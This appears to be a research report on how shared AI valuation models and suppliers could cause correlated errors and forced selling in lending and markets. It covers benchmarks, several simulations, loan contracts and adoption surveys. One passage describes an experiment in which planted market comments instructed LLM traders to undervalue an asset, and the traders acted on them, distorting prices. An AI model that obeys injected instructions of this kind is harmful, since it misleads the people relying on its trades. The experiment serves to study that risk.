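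More capable language models have narrowed the gap with standard machine learning but have not clearly closed it. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tested predictions about household finances and found that language models still did not beat tree-based software overall, although Claude Fable 5.1 came close. In *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), AI agents forecast property prices for areas of Washington, DC, with typical errors of about $34,000 to $44,000, compared with $38,000 from repeating last year's value. The test had only 20 cases from four areas, so these differences mean little. But doing no better than last year's price in a steady market gives no reason to expect that an agent would warn early when prices turn.

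### Extrapolating from recent prices

Language models can also read price movements in the same way. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests that people had entered on a forecasting website. GPT-4o gave the latest week's return more than ten times the weight of the previous week's, while people gave it about three times the weight. Actual returns tended to reverse, so stocks that GPT-4o ranked highly were likely to do worse.

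Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year of monthly S&P 500 returns and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. The two models' answers had a correlation of 0.78, and both put the most weight on recent months. The correlation measures agreement between forecasts, not errors, and two sensible forecasters given the same data would also tend to agree. Their agreement becomes a shared mistake when the pattern they both project does not continue.

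An engine that extrapolates recent price changes could mark a bond below its latest price simply because the price had just fallen. Suppose a bond drops from 100 to 95 during a burst of forced selling. An engine that extrapolated the fall might report 93, and a borrower with a 20% haircut would have to find 5.6 per bond instead of the 4 due at a price of 95. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a financier who sees only prices raises the margin after such a fall but does not assume that the price will keep falling. Engines that extrapolated in the same way would make the spiral worse even if they came from different developers.

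GPT-4o judged the range of possible stock returns much better than GPT-4o-mini judged the range of house prices. Given up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns, GPT-4o produced 80% ranges that contained the next month's return 76.9% of the time. In an earlier survey, company executives' 80% ranges for the whole market contained the actual return only 36% of the time. GPT-4o's average forecast was too optimistic, at 2.2% a month when stocks returned 1.1%. Its ranges may have been better than those for house prices because a long history of returns shows how widely returns vary, while ten comparable homes don't show how widely prices vary.

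### The missing test

No published study has run several lenders' valuation engines on the same collateral through a downturn. Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, proposes a comparison for insurers that lenders could adapt. Researchers would compare predictions that use one shared pretrained model with predictions from separately trained models, keeping the insured properties, storm scenarios, company data and all later calculations the same. Any extra correlation between the errors would then come from the shared model. They would repeat the comparison after each insurer had adapted the model to its own claims, then calculate how a common error changed insurers' reserves.

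For lenders, the collateral might be 1,000 thinly traded bonds and rental buildings, which every engine would value each month. The test would need several versions of the market:

- All lenders use one engine.
- Lenders use engines from different suppliers that run on the same language model.
- The engines use different language models but the same sales data.
- The engines share neither a model nor data.

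Comparing the versions would show how much changing the supplier, model or data protects lenders. Blier-Wong warns that different commercial services can depend on the same underlying model, so a fallback from another vendor may have the same defect. If the first two versions produced similar error correlations, buying from different suppliers would give lenders little protection unless they also checked what each product was built on.

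The test would also need an estimate of each asset's true value that did not create false correlation. One solution is to get two independent appraisals of each asset from people who have not seen the engines' figures, and to measure each engine's error against a different appraisal. As long as the appraisers' own errors were unrelated, they would not add to the covariance between the engines' errors. Researchers would use the differences between the two appraisals to estimate how much noise to remove from the variance of each engine's error.

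Researchers would have to report the error correlation separately for months when prices fell sharply, because large American banks' value-at-risk models looked independent in ordinary times but failed together in the crisis of 1998. They would also apply the same loans and haircuts to every engine's marks and count how many borrowers got a mistaken collateral call from several lenders at once. Two engines with a high error correlation might cause few such calls if the errors were small or the borrowers had plenty of spare collateral.

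Testing language models on a past crisis would not work well, because their training data include accounts of how it ended. Giving a model only the documents available in September 2008 would not remove that knowledge. Researchers could instead save copies of current valuation engines and run them every month until the next downturn. But suppliers update their engines, and an update during a downturn is one of the most likely causes of simultaneous markdowns, so the test would also have to record valuations from the live versions.

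## What happens in simulated markets when firms share models

A simulation can replay the same shocks several times and change only how many valuation models the firms use, which is impossible with a real downturn. In most of the simulations below, each firm or trader has its own money and rules, they act in turn, and a program calculates the resulting prices and bankruptcies. Because the researchers chose the rules, the results can show that a mechanism works but not how likely it is in a real market.

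### Insurers with the same blind spot

Insurers buy models of hurricanes, earthquakes and floods from a few suppliers. Surveys by Bermuda's regulator found that the share of insurers there using only one supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) tested how this dependence could affect insurers as a group.

The simulation has 20,000 properties spread over four regions, and each catastrophe damages every property in one region. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims, and pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Each insurer uses a risk model to estimate its 99.5% value at risk (VaR) for a catastrophe, and takes on new business only while its capital is at least twice that amount.

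The four risk models are equally flawed. Each underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. Heinrich and colleagues simulated 400 histories with every firm using the same model, and 400 each with the firms divided equally among two, three and four models. The same catastrophes occurred on the same dates in all four settings, so only the number of models differed.

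With one model instead of four, about 50% more properties went uninsured, and an average of 52 insurers were in business rather than about 68. Insurers try to spread their risk evenly across regions, which Heinrich and colleagues say is harder with only one model. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, but large ones became much more common. The table counts events in which more than 10% of firms failed.

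| | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 4,212 | 3,013 | 1,981 | 1,561 |
| No reinsurers | 4,385 | 2,453 | 1,686 | 1,229 |
| Half the safety margin | 22,486 | 16,137 | 12,419 | 10,323 |

Reinsurers helped slightly when all firms shared a model, because they absorbed some of the common loss. With two or more models, reinsurers made large events more frequent, since a failing reinsurer can bring down the insurers that rely on it. The safety margin mattered more than the number of models. Firms with one model and the full margin had fewer than half as many large events as firms with four models and half the margin.

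The simulation's design exaggerates the benefit of using different models. Each model is too low in one region and too high in the other three, so the errors of any two models have a correlation of −1/3 across the regions. The language models in the previous section had strongly positive error correlations, so real firms would probably gain less from switching suppliers.

Heinrich and colleagues describe their results as coming from an "entirely hypothetical world", and the insurers in their simulation never sell assets. A firm fails because it has underestimated a risk and taken on too much of it. Lenders could fail in the same way if a shared valuation model overvalued their collateral for years, as the rating agencies overvalued mortgage securities. The simulation is less informative about sudden markdowns, where the damage comes from selling.

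### Traders with a right or a wrong signal

After their panel experiment on how similarly language models trade, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which selling does move prices. The market has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The researchers set the asset's true value at 100, raise it to 120 after a third of the rounds and cut it to 90 after two thirds. Some traders are language models, which receive recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The others, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. The price moves in proportion to net orders.

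As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but left the largest gap, because it traded the least for each dollar of mispricing. The traders' agreement did no harm here because the view they shared was correct.

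The researchers then gave every trader eight market comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and telling the trader to use the lower figure. When the true value jumps from 100 to 120, a trader who believes the comments values the asset at only 92 to 96. The price is still near 100, so the trader sells when it should buy. With only language models trading, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Depending on the model, 42–68% of orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

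This test is harsh because the misleading comments continue for the whole simulation and include an instruction to trade on them, and there are no informed traders who have not read them. Each setting had only three runs. Still, the result shows that a shared input can do the same damage as a shared model.

Each of these markets contained only one family of language models, so they don't show whether mixing suppliers would help. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compared single-family and mixed markets, each with 15 AI traders. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, traders submitted only buy orders in markets that used just Mistral's model, and only sell orders in markets that used just Alibaba's Qwen. Of 30 markets that mixed three model families, four were entirely one-sided.

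Mixing models therefore helped, but it did not guarantee varied orders. When Li and Bandyopadhyay added explanatory text to a layoff announcement in another test, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it ran a third of the traders throughout. A supervisor counting the installed models would have seen no change. Large standing orders kept prices almost still in these markets, so the experiments measure who trades and in which direction, but not how far prices would fall.

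### AI advisers for ordinary investors

Kohli simulated a larger market, in which AI advisers manage portfolios for retail clients by trading the shares of 20 large American companies. Kohli cut real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 into blocks averaging 20 days and drew blocks at random to make new return histories, a method known as bootstrapping. The blocks keep turbulent days together, as in real markets.

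Each adviser uses one of five suppliers, whose market shares match chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. An adviser's opinion of a stock has one part common to all suppliers, another specific to its supplier and a third specific to the client. Advisers also expect recent price moves to continue. Kohli based the strength of the common part on the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured, but the simulated advisers follow fixed rules and don't run a language model.

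Automatic rules then limit clients' risk. Half the clients have a volatility target, which cuts their shareholdings when the portfolio's estimated volatility exceeds a limit. If the limit is 12% and the estimate rises to 24%, the software sells half the shares. Three in ten clients have a drawdown rule, which halves their shareholdings once the portfolio has lost 15% from its peak. The advisers check these rules every day and trade at once. Clients also consult their advisers more often after a large market move.

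Kohli's main measure is the five-day market fall that the AI advisers cause in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. Kohli also ran the simulation with traditional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The AI advisers caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, mainly because their checks and trades happened at the same time.

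Market-wide selling did not increase as more clients used the same supplier. If anything, it decreased slightly. In a version of the simulation where advisers acted more strongly on their opinions, the worst-case fall was 2.05% when the opinions were independent and 1.44% when every adviser used one supplier.

### Why shared opinions mostly cancelled out

Shared opinions mostly move money from one share to another, whereas the automatic rules sell some of everything a client holds, so concentration does little harm to the market as a whole. Concentration might even help because, in Kohli's model, prices move with the square root of the unabsorbed buying or selling, so four times as much selling lowers a price twice as far.

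Suppose each share's price differs from its underlying level by the square root of its net buying or selling. If advisers' shared opinions have led to net buying of 9 in one share and net selling of 9 in another, the first price is 3 above its level and the second is 3 below, so their average has not moved. Risk rules then trigger the sale of 1 of each. The first price drops to 2.83 (√8) above its level and the second to 3.16 (√10) below, so the average falls by only 0.17. Without the advisers' earlier trades, both prices and their average would have fallen by 1.

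With linear impact, where twice the selling always moves the price twice as far, the average would fall by 1 in both cases. When Kohli reran the strong-opinion markets with linear impact, the coefficient linking concentration to selling shrank from −0.34 to −0.10, each with a margin of error of about 0.17. This fits the explanation, but the margins overlap, so the rerun is weak evidence that concentration helps. The more important finding, that concentration does not increase market-wide selling, held under both assumptions.

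The assumption about price impact matters more for how bad a crash can get. Square-root impact limits a spiral because each further sale moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli used linear impact and gave every client a risk rule, the worst-case fall was 3.1% when advisers managed 5% of the market and 10.5% when they managed 20%. The ten-fund example near the start of this report also used linear impact. Kohli's data cover only large companies' shares, and the simulation leaves out bonds and other assets that are harder to sell.

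### When one supplier gets it wrong

Kohli also tested an error, such as a misreading of the news or a corrupted data feed, that makes advisers pessimistic about the whole market for five days. In this test, the market fell much more when the error hit a larger supplier, dropping 1.05% when the supplier served 80% of clients, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%.

When the same error hit every supplier, the fall was 1.22% with today's market shares and 1.28% with ten suppliers of equal share. Having more suppliers protects against a fault at one of them, but not against a fault in something they all use.

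In all three simulations, sharing was dangerous when it spread errors that did not cancel out. Insurers that shared a deliberately flawed model had more joint failures. Ross and colleagues' traders made prices more accurate until they all read the same false comments. In Kohli's simulation, shared opinions about individual companies largely cancelled out, but a shared mistake about the market did not. By analogy, a valuation engine's errors would largely cancel out if it undervalued some buildings and overvalued others, but not if it undervalued every office building.

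### Spreading out the selling

Kohli compared several ways to reduce the worst-case fall, using the same clients, opinions and market histories with and without each change. Advisers managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of today's shares | No measurable change | ±5 points |
| More personalised opinions | +6% | ±3 points |
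| Strong random noise added to opinions | +12% | ±4 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | ±6 points |
| A daily cap on advisers' trading when it is unusually heavy | −35% | ±4 points |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% | ±6 points |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 points |

Adding noise made the advisers trade far more but did not make their risk rules act at different times. Varying the rules means giving clients different volatility limits, loss thresholds, and lengths of price history for estimating volatility. Once advisers' orders exceed 20% of a day's normal trading, the cap limits them to 10%. The cap applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two measures, because the advisers' orders then rarely reached the 20% threshold.

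The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every client had a volatility target, varying the rules cut the fall by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every client had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut the fall by 34%, but varying the rules had no clear effect. Kohli suggests this is because clients with different portfolios already reached their loss thresholds on different days. A collateral call resembles the drawdown rule, since a loss triggers it and it can require a large sale. Giving borrowers more time might therefore help more than setting slightly different haircuts, though nobody has simulated this.

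The combined measures cut the worst-case fall by 59% to 70% in all 14 alternative versions of the simulation, including one with linear impact. In another version, where buyers withdrew much more sharply in a crisis, one of three markets collapsed without the measures and none did with them. The measures had no detectable cost to clients, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

Kohli also replayed real crashes with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The 2020 crash, in which the 20 shares fell by about 40%, became 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the combined measures. The 2008 crash did not get deeper, because advisers sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before prices reached their lowest point. The danger was therefore greatest in fast crashes, in which few rules would have had time to switch from selling to buying.

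Supplier concentration also had no value in predicting a market's worst-case fall. Kohli created 240 markets with randomly chosen features and tried to forecast each one's worst-case fall from its first half. An index that combined the variability of advisers' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the differences between markets. The index measures synchronized trading directly, whatever its cause, but a supervisor would need data on all advisers' trades to calculate it.

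### Models that look at the same features

Two trading models can share a weakness even if their forecasts usually differ. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) distinguish two steps in a trading model, which first turns market data into a set of features, its *representation* of the market, and then weights those features to produce a forecast. Two models may use nearly the same features but weight them differently.

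Two models might value office buildings from rent, size and location. One gives most weight to rent and the other to location, so their valuations often differ. Neither uses the number of leases about to expire. If tenants start to leave, neither valuation will reflect this at first, and both may fall when the lower rents appear in the data.

Qiu and Han prove that the gap between two models' forecasts has an upper limit that depends on the differences between their weights and between their features. As the features converge, only differences in weights can keep the forecasts apart. Qiu and Han expect this to matter most in a crisis, and expect instability to rise sharply once the features become similar enough, even if the models are not identical.

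Qiu and Han propose an experiment with two groups of traders whose forecasts differ by the same amount on average, but only one group uses similar features. Both groups would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If they are right, the groups would behave alike until the shocks arrived, and then the traders with similar features would sell together. This remains a hypothesis because the draft contains no simulation results, although its conclusion describes the threshold as if it had been found.

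If the hypothesis holds, comparing the engines' valuations in ordinary months would understate their shared risk, much as a similar comparison of American banks' VaR models would have before the 1998 crisis.

### The missing lenders

None of these simulations combines a shared valuation model with lenders, haircuts and collateral calls. The closest is *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026). In each market, 15 AI borrowers from three families of small models can borrow dollar-linked coins against a crypto token. Software allows new borrowing up to 70% of the collateral's value, equivalent to a 30% haircut. If debt exceeds 80% of that value, the software sells some of the collateral.

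The borrowers all have the same three options, which are to borrow more, repay or do nothing. In some markets every borrower saw the options in the same order, while in others the order varied. The order had nothing to do with the token's value, yet markets that listed borrowing first for everyone ended with 58% more debt than markets that listed repayment first. The 30% haircut blocked much of the extra borrowing that borrowers requested, but no rule made anyone repay, so the difference in repayments remained almost unchanged.

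No borrower reached the 80% limit, so Li calculated what a sudden 30% price fall would have cost the lenders. Their losses were about four times as large in the borrowing-first markets, because the extra debt left more borrowers with too little collateral to cover the loan and the 8% bonus paid to whoever liquidates it. This result comes from small models. Larger ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, did not trade in a test without news, and the shared order affected them less in a market with news.

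Li also tested which price to use when valuing the collateral. The software used the price in the market's own trading pool, which rises whenever someone borrows to buy. In the borrowing-first markets, 16 borrowers obeyed the limit but still ended with debt above 70% of their collateral's value at the outside price. When Li replayed the same requests using the outside price, no borrower ended above 70%.

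After a 30% price fall, lenders in the shared-menu markets stood to lose an average of 215 coins per market if the software used the outside price to decide when to sell collateral, and 586 if it used the pool price. With the pool price, each forced sale lowered the price and set off further sales. Binance's use of its own order book to value collateral carried the same risk in October 2025.

*Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates lending to funds without a shared AI model. The funds borrow from banks to buy an asset and must sell some of it when they exceed the banks' leverage limits. Price changes follow a normal distribution when funds don't borrow, but forced sales make large falls more common and sometimes cause crashes. Limits that tighten when volatility rises make extreme price changes worse, because funds borrow more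 in calm periods and have to cut back faster afterwards.

| Simulation | What firms or traders share | Loans against assets | Forced sales | Sales move prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues | A flawed risk model | No | No | No |
| Ross and colleagues | A language model and its information | No | No | Yes |
| Kohli | Suppliers and risk rules | No | Yes, through risk rules | Yes |
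| Li | The order of a menu | Yes | Possible, but none occurred | Yes |
| Thurner and colleagues | Not the subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding lenders could remove two of the protections seen in these results. Ross and colleagues' traders corrected prices by buying the asset when it was too cheap. A lender with an accurate engine can avoid a mistaken margin call, but it doesn't normally buy the collateral. In Kohli's market, an adviser who sold one share bought another. If a shared engine marks one bond 10% too low and a second 10% too high, owners of the first may have to sell, but nobody has to buy the second. Errors that cancel out in an investment portfolio can therefore still cause one-sided selling of collateral.

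Infrequent revaluation and borrowers' spare cash also protect lending, and Kohli's market has neither. The effect of the insurers' safety margin suggests these buffers could matter a great deal.

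## What lenders use today to value collateral

The loan contract determines how often the lender revalues the collateral and what it can demand after a markdown, so infrequent revaluation and spare cash protect some borrowers much better than others. The table gives the usual terms, though individual contracts vary.

| Contract | Who sets the value | How often | What a fall triggers | Machine learning in the valuation |
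|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repo | Both parties, or an agent in tri-party repo | Daily | A call due the same or the next day | Some services that price thinly traded bonds |
| Derivatives | The clearing house, or the party making the call | At least daily | Variation margin due within about a day | Little public sign of it |
| Margin loans | The broker | Daily or continuously | A call, or an immediate sale by the broker | Little need, since most collateral has a market price |
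| Warehouse lines | The lending bank | Daily, or when the bank chooses | A call due within a day or two | AVMs on some lines backed by houses |
| Loans to private funds | Usually the fund's manager, subject to challenge | Quarterly, or after listed events | Limits on borrowing, then repayment over weeks or months | No public figures |
| Commercial property loans | An appraiser | At signing, then yearly or less | Withheld rent, partial repayment or a smaller loan at renewal | AVMs on some small loans |
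| Home mortgages | An appraiser or an AVM | At signing | No collateral call | Widespread |

The first four contracts can force a sale within days, and most of their collateral either trades often or has a price from a specialist service. Lenders use automated valuation models (AVMs) most for home mortgages, where a markdown doesn't trigger a margin call.

### Where a markdown becomes a call within days

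Under standard repo agreements, the parties take prices from a generally recognised source that both accept. In American tri-party repo, one bank, BNY, has valued the collateral for every dealer and lender since JPMorgan Chase left the business in the late 2010s. A fault in BNY's price feed could therefore change the collateral values on thousands of loans in one evening. Most of the collateral is government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities, though, and the next morning's trading would expose a wrong price.

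In derivatives trades outside clearing houses, the party owed money usually calculates the amount, but the other party also values the trade and benefits from a lower figure. Suppose a bank demands $12 million and a fund thinks it owes $9 million. Under the standard American collateral agreement, the fund pays the $9 million, and the disputed $3 million depends on a new valuation that uses quotes from up to four other dealers. A valuation error therefore goes unchallenged only if both parties make it, and survives a dispute only if the other dealers make it too.

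Margin loans give the borrower the least protection. American rules let an investor borrow half the price of a share and require the investor's stake to stay above 25% of its value. An investor who buys $100 of shares with a $50 loan reaches that limit when the shares fall to about $66.70. The broker can then sell them without contacting the investor first. Since the shares have a public price, a valuation model adds almost nothing.

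The collapse of Archegos, an American family investment firm, in March 2021 shows how such lenders treat each other. Archegos used derivatives with several banks to build large positions in the same few shares, and when the shares fell it could not meet its margin calls. The banks discussed an orderly sale but did not agree to one. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold early and lost little by comparison, while Credit Suisse sold more slowly and lost about $5.5 billion. This supports the run-or-stay model, in which a lender that waits sells last.

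A warehouse line finances a mortgage company for the few weeks between making a home loan and selling it. The bank can make margin calls on the mortgage company, but not on the homeowner. Many lines are legally repos, and the bank can value the loans at its own discretion. When the subprime lender New Century got into trouble in March 2007, its warehouse banks stopped funding it, and it was bankrupt within a month.

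Mortgage investment trusts, which hold mortgage bonds with borrowed money, went through something similar in March 2020. AG Mortgage Investment Trust announced it could not meet its margin calls and sued the Royal Bank of Canada over the prices the bank had assigned to the trust's bonds. In April, several lenders to such trusts agreed to hold off on enforcing their margin calls. The market recovered over the following months, so borrowers given extra time could avoid selling at the lowest prices.

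### Where the borrower has time

Banks lend to private funds against assets that rarely trade, such as whole companies or loans to mid-sized firms. The fund's manager normally values these assets each quarter. Suppose a fund owes 20 against assets worth 100 and has promised to keep its debt below 30% of their value. The assets can fall by a third before the fund breaks that promise, and even then the contract usually gives it weeks or months to repay.

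Banks that finance private credit funds often agree to lower the value of a loan only after an event listed in the contract, such as a missed payment or a jump in the company's debt relative to its profit. A supplier's update to its valuation engine would not normally count, so the bank could not mark the loan down in response. Some facilities do allow the bank to revalue freely, but there are no public figures on how common these facilities are.

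In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how managers value private assets and found that many revalued them outside the normal schedule after market shocks but had not defined which events should trigger an off-schedule revaluation. These revaluations could cluster after bad news even if every manager used a different model.

Commercial property lenders respond even more slowly to falling values. Many European contracts cap the loan as a share of the building's value, while American ones more often let the lender hold back rent if income falls too low relative to the debt payments. British commercial property lost over 40% of its value between 2007 and 2009, which put many loans above their caps. Lenders mostly waived the breaches or extended the loans, because selling the buildings would have forced them to realize the losses.

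The new value matters to most owners when their loan ends and they need to refinance. An owner who borrowed 60 against a building worth 100 can borrow only 45 on the same terms if its value has dropped to 75, and must find another 15 to repay the old loan. If loans run for ten years and their end dates are evenly spread, a valuation error that lasts three months affects about 2.5% of them.

### Home mortgages and the slower effects of a shared AVM

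Ordinary mortgages carry no collateral calls, so the earlier example of landlords getting calls on the same day applies to special loans to investors, not to most homeowners. A shared AVM would affect homeowners by changing the credit they can get next.

Home equity lines let American homeowners borrow against a house as they need to. A lender can freeze a line if the house has lost significant value. Under the official commentary on the rules, a fall is significant if it removes half of the initial cushion. A house worth $100,000 with a $50,000 mortgage and a $30,000 line has a cushion of the remaining $20,000, so the lender can freeze the line once the value falls to $90,000. An automated valuation model (AVM) that undervalued the house by 10% would show the same fall even if the house had lost no value.

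Lenders froze many home equity lines of credit in 2008, and Countrywide alone suspended about 122,000 early that year. Borrowers later sued several banks, alleging that faulty automated valuation models (AVMs) had undervalued their houses. House prices were falling, so the freezes were probably more a response to a common shock than to a shared error. Still, this may be the closest precedent for lenders using AVMs to cut many borrowers' credit at once. The households could no longer draw on these lines, but they did not have to sell their houses.

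Refinancing works in a similar way, but with appraisals as a safeguard against low estimates. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, each run a valuation model and can accept a loan without an appraisal if the model supports the lender's estimate of the home's value. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that almost half of the loans they bought in early 2021 had no appraisal, most of them refinancings. If the model's estimate is too low, the lender generally orders an appraisal, which delays the loan and costs the borrower a few hundred dollars, but if it is too high, the loan goes through without one. Errors in these two models would therefore tend to build up as excessive lending, much as errors in the mortgage ratings did before 2008.

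The remaining channel is provisions, the money banks set aside for expected losses. Suppose a bank has lent $225,000 against a house worth $300,000, expects to lose a fifth of a repossessed house's value to costs and a quick sale, and puts the chance of default at 2%. A sale would bring in $240,000, so the bank expects no loss. If the AVM cuts the value to $255,000, a sale would bring in $204,000, leaving a loss of $21,000 if the borrower defaults and an expected loss of $420. Across 50,000 such loans, the bank would set aside $21 million. That reduces its profit and may lead it to lend less, but it does not force anyone to sell.

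### Who supplies the numbers

A handful of companies, including Cotality, ICE, Clear Capital, HouseCanary and Veros, sell automated valuation models to American lenders, and many large lenders compare several models. No official body publishes the companies' market shares. Cotality's and ATTOM's property records overlap, which suggests that estimates from different suppliers are less independent than the number of suppliers would indicate.

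For bonds, the main pricing services are ICE, Bloomberg, S&P Global and the London Stock Exchange Group. ICE values about three million fixed-income securities a day, most of which do not trade on a given day. Three of the four grew by buying competitors or large data businesses: ICE bought Interactive Data in 2015, the London Stock Exchange Group bought Refinitiv in 2021, and S&P Global bought IHS Markit in 2022. Danielsson and Uthemann worried that competition and financial authorities had not fully appreciated how such mergers could affect systemic risk. The FCA's *Wholesale Data Market Study* (2024) found that a few firms dominated the supply of benchmarks, credit ratings data and market data services, but it focused mainly on prices and competition, not errors.

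Bloomberg and the trading platform MarketAxess already sell corporate bond prices that they say are produced by machine learning, and both update them many times a day. American dealers must report their corporate bond trades to a public database, so competing models can be trained on many of the same trades. If a burst of forced sales entered the database, several models could lower their prices together, even if they shared no code.

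Traders use these prices to decide what to bid. There are no public figures on how many lenders also use them for collateral calls, but shared machine learning models and daily calls are most likely to occur together in the repo financing of thinly traded corporate bonds.

Cici, Gibson and Merrick, in *Missing the Marks?* (2011), found that American mutual funds gave different values to identical corporate bonds on the same date. The values differed more for less liquid bonds and in more volatile markets, which is when a variety of values is most useful. Their data predate both the mergers and the machine learning products, so the spread may be narrower now.

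Aladdin, the risk platform that the asset manager BlackRock uses and sells to others, is the most widely discussed case of concentration in financial software. In 2020 the *Financial Times* counted $21.6 trillion in assets on the platform from only a third of its 240 clients. Its users are mainly investors. They use it to estimate how much they could lose and to manage trades, and they can choose many of the assumptions. An error in its risk estimates would therefore be more likely to make investors cut positions on their own than to make lenders issue margin calls.

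In August 2015, a failure in one accounting system disrupted valuations at many firms at once. BNY used SunGard software to calculate the daily value of funds, and the software failed in the same week that American shares fell sharply on 24 August. More than 1,000 funds had missing or wrong values for several days, while BNY and the fund companies used older prices and manual estimates. The failure did not cause a fire sale, partly because a fund's published value does not trigger a margin call. But it shows that shared software can fail in the same week that markets fall, and that firms may need days to replace the numbers.

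### Zillow's exit from home-buying

The best-documented failure of a machine learning valuation in housing happened at Zillow, an American property website. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from owners, planning to repair them lightly and resell them within months. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it said it would end the program and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices a few months ahead.

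Besides its forecasting errors, Zillow had deliberately raised its offers to buy more homes, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Even a model that is right on average is costly for the buyer, because owners choose which offers to accept. Zillow said at the time that half of its estimates for homes not on the market were within 6.9% of the sale price. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 10%. If owners accept only offers above what their home is worth, the buyer then overpays by about 8% on average. Inspections and fees reduce this loss but don't remove it. A lender faces the same problem if borrowers can choose which assets to pledge.

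Zillow's competitors Opendoor and Offerpad, which used their own pricing systems, kept buying. That suggests the error was largely Zillow's own, and other buyers were ready to take its homes. In early 2022 Zillow reported that it was selling the homes faster and on better terms than it expected.

By contrast, when mortgage rates rose in 2022, house prices fell in many of the cities where these companies operated. Opendoor used its own valuation engine but was exposed to the same shock as the others, and it wrote down its homes by $573 million in the third quarter.

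House valuations can lead to collateral calls on companies that borrow against homes. Opendoor finances homes with loans from banks and investors. According to its annual reports, the amount it can borrow against a home generally shrinks if the home stays unsold for too long or the financed homes perform badly, and Opendoor then has to add homes or repay part of the loan. Lenders to companies that own thousands of rental houses often have similar rights. If those lenders used the same automated valuation model, a mistaken markdown could force several companies to find cash at the same time, even though no household would get a call.

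### What the adoption surveys count

Official surveys show that banks use a lot of AI but contain almost no information about collateral. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, is based on responses from 196 firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the two regulators warned that the samples differ. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier.

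Generative AI made up 56% of the systems. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The categories are not identical, but an increase this large suggests that firms are moving from models they trained themselves to models that many others also use.

Supplier concentration differs between cloud services, models and data. In the 2026 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's note on the 2024 survey, gives top-three shares of 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. If the top three model suppliers split that 44% equally, two relationships picked at random would involve the same one of them about 6% of the time. The same calculation for cloud services in 2026 gives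 21%. Unequal shares would raise both figures. A shared cloud supplier can cause a joint outage, but it does not make two models estimate the same price, so the 6% figure is more relevant to whether lenders' valuations match.

Firms may struggle to notice a supplier's mistake. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that only 24% of the firms it covers claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

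People still make most of the important decisions. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy. Another 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and a collateral call is easy to write as a fixed rule. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

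Nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A European Central Bank study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), examined what they use AI for. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and reports the study's conclusion that a small group of providers could expose firms to shared risks even if they use the technology for different tasks. Weistroffer also called for better data on AI use.

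None of these lists includes valuing collateral, and neither do the uses of AI in lending that the Bank of England described in 2025. Few lenders may use AI for it, or they may buy marks from a pricing service and not think of them as AI.

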